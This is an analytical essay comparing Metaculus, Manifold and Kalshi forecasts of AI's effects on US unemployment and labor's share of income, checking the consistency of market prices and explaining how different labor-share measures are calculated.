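Even a perfect version of the comparison would not give the total effect of AI. In the stagnation scenario, companies can still lay people off using the AI of 2026. The ordinary forecast, meanwhile, already allows for some chance of stagnation, which makes the gap smaller than the difference between stagnation and continued progress. Suppose forecasters think stagnation has a 20% chance. Treating the medians as averages, the forecast with continued progress, *x*, has to satisfy

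0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × *x* = −0.94

which gives *x* ≈ −1.4%. The difference between progress and stagnation would then be about 2.3 points instead of 1.8.

Whatever stopped AI from improving could also affect jobs directly. Metaculus' related question on AI funding, *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, lists as one reason for lower employment in 2030 that stagnation might resemble the end of the dot-com boom. If forecasters expect a stock-market crash to accompany stagnation, their stagnation forecast includes the jobs lost in the crash, and the gap between it and the forecast for continued AI progress understates how many jobs that progress would eliminate.

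Recession risk seems to matter less than AI in the December forecasts. If forecasters assume the economy grows, their median for 2030 is −0.41%, only about half a percentage point better than the ordinary forecast.

The stagnation question also casts doubt on a claim Metaculus made at launch. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% over the decade, while Hub forecasters expected it to shrink by about 3%. Metaculus attributed the six-point difference to expectations about AI. But even if AI stagnates, the December median for 2035 is only +0.7%, more than two points below the official projection. The spread of existing AI could explain some of that gap, but so could pessimism about immigration, aging or growth.

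### Do the prices fit together?

In December 2025, Manifold traders gave an 18% chance that AI would cause unemployment above 10% before 2030. In the market that depends on a poll of economists, they gave a 20% chance that AI would raise unemployment by at least 3 points by the end of 2029. The smaller rise is rightly priced as more likely, but the gap is too narrow. The two prices imply that if AI raised unemployment by at least 3 points, there would be about a 90% chance of it passing 10%. A 3-point rise from the 4.5% of late 2025 would bring it to only 7.5%.

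Kalshi's real-money prices suggest that if unemployment rose to 7.5%, it would go on to pass 10% a little over half the time. In May 2026 the last trades on whether unemployment would exceed various levels before 2030 were at 68% for 7%, 63% for 8% and 35% for 10%, according to Octagon AI, a site that tracks prediction markets. At that ratio, an 18% chance of passing 10% implies about a 33% chance of the 3-point rise to 7.5%. The poll requirement could explain part of why the 3-point market's price was lower than that. A simpler explanation is that the market's two traders had not changed the price since October.

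Larger groups make similar mistakes. In April 2025, Manifold showed a 27% chance that unemployment would reach 10% between the 2024 and 2028 presidential elections, but only a 25% chance that it would exceed 10% before 2030, even though the later deadline allows an extra year. Kalshi's traders made the same kind of mistake with real money at stake. A share paying $1 if unemployment exceeded 6% cost $0.91, while one for exceeding 5% cost $0.88, even though the second would pay out whenever the first did. Prices like these usually mean that hardly anyone is trading.

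By about June, Kalshi's odds were 75% that unemployment would exceed 7% and 47% that it would exceed 9%, according to Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*.

The Hub's forecasters put a 25% chance on employment in 2030 being at least 6.2% below its 2025 level. With a labor force of today's size, that would mean unemployment of about 10%. Their estimate is close to Manifold's 25% for any cause and well below the 55% on txmerritt's question a year earlier. Some difference is natural, because the Hub's question wouldn't count a single month of 10% unemployment followed by a recovery. But that doesn't seem enough to explain a probability more than twice as high, and the 55% probably reflects who chose to answer.

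In April 2026, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* gave an 89% chance that unemployment would be 18% or lower on 14 February 2029, which leaves an 11% chance of higher unemployment than in the Great Recession or the pandemic. Its answers about inflation, inequality, profit margins and the stock market were all within three points of 89%. Traders seem to have settled on roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI transforms the economy and applied it to every answer.

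Forecasters disagree most about young people. In September 2025, 46 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the unemployment rate for recent college graduates in the United States* (2025) gave a 34% chance that recent graduates' unemployment would reach 20% for three months before 2030. The Hub's forecasters now give only a 25% chance that new graduates' unemployment will exceed 11.7% in 2030. Both could be right if graduate unemployment rose sharply and then fell before 2030, but hardly anyone who expects AI to eliminate entry-level jobs expects those jobs to return so soon.

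## Is labor's share of income falling as forecast?

Workers' share of US income fell in 2025 and fell faster in 2026, to its lowest level since the main official series began in 1947. Manifold traders had rightly thought a fall in 2025 was likely. Metaculus forecasters expect the share to keep falling until at least 2035, but their median forecast implies a slower decline than the past year's.

### One payroll, three shares

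The labor share is workers' pay and benefits divided by one of several totals, such as gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production in the United States. Employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which they received less than half.

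Most headlines use a higher figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, gives a labor share of 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest in the series. This figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, so it leaves out government, nonprofits and households. It also includes an estimate of self-employed people's labor income, which assumes they earn as much per hour as employees.

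Labor's share is higher still when measured against national income, which leaves out depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and software lose as they age. Depreciation is roughly a sixth of gross domestic income, so about $83 of every $100 is left, and the same $49.60 of pay is about 59.5% of that. If depreciation were one percentage point higher, the share would be about 0.7 points higher.

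| Total | What it covers | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic income | The whole economy, before depreciation | 49.6% (Q3 2026) |
| Nonfarm business output | About 76% of GDP, before depreciation | 52.8% (Q2 2026, September estimate) |
| National income | The whole economy, after depreciation | about 59.5% (Q3 2026, calculated) |

News reports often confuse these measures. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), about a speech by Barr of the Federal Reserve, applies the 52.8% figure to national income, while the newsletter Popular Information applies it to GDP. Anyone who compared that figure with Metaculus's forecast of 57.8% for 2030 would think forecasters expect labor's share to rise.

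The 52.8% is also out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, an index in which 2017 equals 100, stood at 94.4 for the second quarter and 93.7 for the third when the agency updated it on 5 November. Using the September release to convert these to percentages gives about 53.3% and 53.0%. The third-quarter share is therefore the new record low, although it is higher than the old one. Revisions of this size are common. The first-quarter share was 54.1% when first published in May (neilsethi, *Productivity*), 53.7% a month later (Quartz, 2026), and about 54.0% based on the November index.

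### Unit labor costs and prices

The labor share falls when the cost of labor in each unit of output grows more slowly than the price of that output. This follows from the definition:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) / (price × quantity) = unit labor cost / price

Unit labor cost is hourly pay divided by productivity, the quantity produced per hour. A raise increases the labor share only if it is bigger than the growth in productivity and prices combined.

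Labor's share fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8% in the second because output prices rose faster than unit labor costs. According to the September release, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.6% in the second quarter and productivity at 1.4%, so unit labor costs rose 1.2%, while output prices rose 7.4%. Dividing 1.012 by 1.074 shows that labor's share fell at an annual rate of about 5.8%, or 1.5% in one quarter. That would bring it from 53.7% to 52.9%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

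In the third quarter, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and unit labor costs fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The fall in the index implies that prices rose by only about 2%. So the share fell in the spring mainly because prices rose faster than pay. In the summer it fell because workers' output per hour rose faster than their pay, and only this second pattern looks much like what people expect from AI.

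### The Manifold market on 2025

Manifold's *Will labor’s share of income decline in 2025?* stood at 69% on 16 December 2025, with 15 traders. It resolves YES if labor's share of income in the nonfarm business sector falls between the first and fourth quarters of 2025, as shown on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database.

By 5 March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series on FRED showed 97.867 for the first quarter and 95.247 for the fourth, a fall of 2.7%. That meets the condition for YES, but no record of Manifold's ruling has been found. The December price has a Brier score of 0.096 against the official data.

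Later revisions roughly halved the decline, to about 1.3% over the market's period. The fourth-quarter figure is now 95.643. Year-on-year changes published in November show the first quarter of 2026 down 1.4% on a year earlier, which implies a revised figure of about 96.9 for the first quarter of 2025.

The traders had less data than those in the unemployment markets, who had seen nearly all of the year's figures by mid-December. This market closed on 30 December, before the government published third-quarter productivity figures on 8 January 2026. Measuring from the first quarter made YES more likely, because labor's share had jumped that quarter as output shrank and hourly pay rose quickly. Measured from the end of 2024 instead, the decline would have been only 1.7% on the March figures.

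### Metaculus's forecast for 2030

According to Metaculus, the Labor Hub's median forecast on 5 December 2026 was a labor share of 57.8% in 2030, with a middle range of 53.4% to 60.7% from 37 forecasters. For 2035, the median was 55.7% and the middle range was 51.0% to 60.3%, from 50 forecasters.

The title of Metaculus' *What will the labor share of national income (%) be* has referred to national income since at least June, although the page's web address has used both gross domestic income and national income at different times. The forecasts make sense only for national income. If the question used gross domestic income, the median would mean a rise of eight percentage points in about four years. Even on the nonfarm business measure, forecasters would be giving a better than 75% chance that labor's share will rise. Labor's share of national income is now about 59.5%, so the median forecast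 is a moderate fall, and today's level is inside the middle range of forecasts. A few forecasters may still have had another measure in mind, which would pull the median down.

On this reading, the median implies a fall of about 1.7 points by 2030 and 3.8 by 2035. For a given national income, workers in 2030 would receive nearly 3% less than they would with today's share. Judging by the shape of the forecast, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the share will be higher in 2030 than it is now. One of the main arguments on the question's page for a higher share is that an aging population will make workers scarce. An argument there for a lower share is that access to the best AI models is narrowing, which gives the companies that have it more power.

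The median forecast is a fall of 1.7 points in four years, or about 0.4 points a year. The nonfarm business share has fallen at the same average rate since early 2000, when it was 63.9%, but it fell by almost 0.9 points over the past year. The two measures use different totals, so the comparison is rough, but the median forecast looks like a continuation of the old trend. Forecasters also give a 25% chance that labor's share will drop by six points or more by 2030, which reflects the possibility that AI causes a much bigger fall.

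The Hub's other forecasts imply a steeper fall than its median labor-share forecast does. They predict that productivity will rise 15.4% between 2025 and 2030, or 2.9% a year, while the median hourly wage rises 1.5%. (The wage figure must be after inflation, since hourly pay rose 4.3% in 2025 alone.) If everyone's pay grew like the median wage, the labor share would drop to about 53%. For it to be 57.8% instead, average pay would have to rise by about 11%, with most of the gain going to people who already earn more than the median. That is possible, but different and fairly small groups made the three forecasts, and probably few people checked them against each other.

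We found no other question on either site with a labor-share threshold for a date up to 2030. The closest is Manifold's *Will an AI Labor Shock Crash Markets by 2035?*, which requires a stock-market fall of at least 30% caused mainly by AI and robots reducing the value of human labor. Its probability was 40% in February 2026, with four traders.

### Is AI lowering the share?

The argument that labor's share is falling as forecast starts from how easily companies can replace people with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. If the elasticity is 1, the extra capital firms buy offsets its lower price, so labor's share doesn't change. Suppose workers get 60% of income and capital becomes 10% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms use about 15%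 more capital per worker, spending on capital rises by about 5% relative to pay, and labor's share drops to just under 59%. AI agents that can do a person's whole job would presumably make the elasticity higher.

Labor's share of income was falling long before companies could adopt AI agents, so a decline does not by itself show that they are adopting them. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) goes too far when it uses this theory to call a falling share the "surefire marker" of adoption. The share stayed around 63% through the late 20th century, then began a sustained decline in the early 2000s and dropped sharply in the financial crisis, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that it was mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010. So around 7 of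 the 11 points lost since 2000 had already gone by the 2010s.

The economist Brent Neiman makes a better case that technology lowered labor's share in an essay excerpted by Leiter Reports (2026). More than a decade ago, he and Loukas Karabarbounis found that labor shares had fallen in most of the countries they studied, including Germany and Japan. Neiman thinks new technology is probably the most important cause, more important than the market power of big companies, and that AI is only the latest example. The international pattern favors a cause that many countries share, but that cause could also be globalization. If Neiman is right, we should expect AI to continue the decline, and it will be hard to separate its effect from that of earlier technology.

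Economists who think AI is already lowering labor's share point to rising output combined with weak hiring. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes employers getting more out of their existing staff while investors and owners collect the gains. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the record low in labor's share at least partly to AI adoption. Productivity in the first quarter of 2026 was up 2.9% on a year earlier. But its growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.1% a year, the same as the average since 1947, so any AI effect would be limited to a year or two of faster growth.

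The timing of the decline also fits poorly with the AI explanation. On the revised figures, about 60% of the fall since the end of 2025 happened in the second quarter of 2026. The September release showed productivity growing at a modest 1.4% that quarter and prices at 7.4%. Nonfinancial companies' profits per unit of output were 17.8% higher than a year earlier, while their unit labor costs had risen 0.4%. Companies seem to have raised prices faster than wages, which they can do without AI.

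Job losses can't account for much of the fall either. Ahn and Carollo estimated that AI had raised the natural rate of unemployment by 0.2 percentage points. If all those people would otherwise have earned average pay, and output hadn't changed, the loss of their pay would lower the labor share by about 0.1 points. The share has fallen by around 1.8 points since the first quarter of 2025. If AI explains most of that fall, it must be holding down the pay of people who still have jobs, or raising profits without replacing workers.

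The AI boom could lower labor's share of income by changing the mix of industries. Chipmakers and cloud companies pay out a small part of their income in wages, so the national share falls as they become a larger part of the economy, even if no company changes the share it pays. Suppose workers get 30% of income in those industries and 56% everywhere else. If those industries grow from 10% to 12% of the economy, the national share drops by about half a percentage point.

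Workers' weaker bargaining power is the main alternative to technology as an explanation for the long decline. GDN Online lists shrinking unions and the move of well-paid factory work overseas among the causes. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026), points out that before 2000 the share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could push for raises. This time it fell despite low unemployment, which suggests that workers have lost some of that power. Unions have been shrinking for decades, though, so their decline doesn't explain why the share fell faster in 2026.

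Part of the fall may come from how statisticians measure income. Platypus Economics points to their treatment of business owners' income and depreciation. When an owner takes profit instead of salary for the same work, the measured labor share falls. Depreciation matters more as companies spend more on chips and software, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years. In an economy with $100 of gross income, $16 of depreciation and $50 of pay, workers get 59.5% of income after depreciation. If depreciation rises to $18 and that percentage stays the same, pay falls to $48.80 and labor's share of gross income falls by 1.2 points. A data-center boom could lower the headline figure this way without changing labor's share of national income, which Metaculus asks about. Bernstein accepts that measurement exaggerates the decline, but thinks part of it is real and doesn't expect that part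 to reverse soon.
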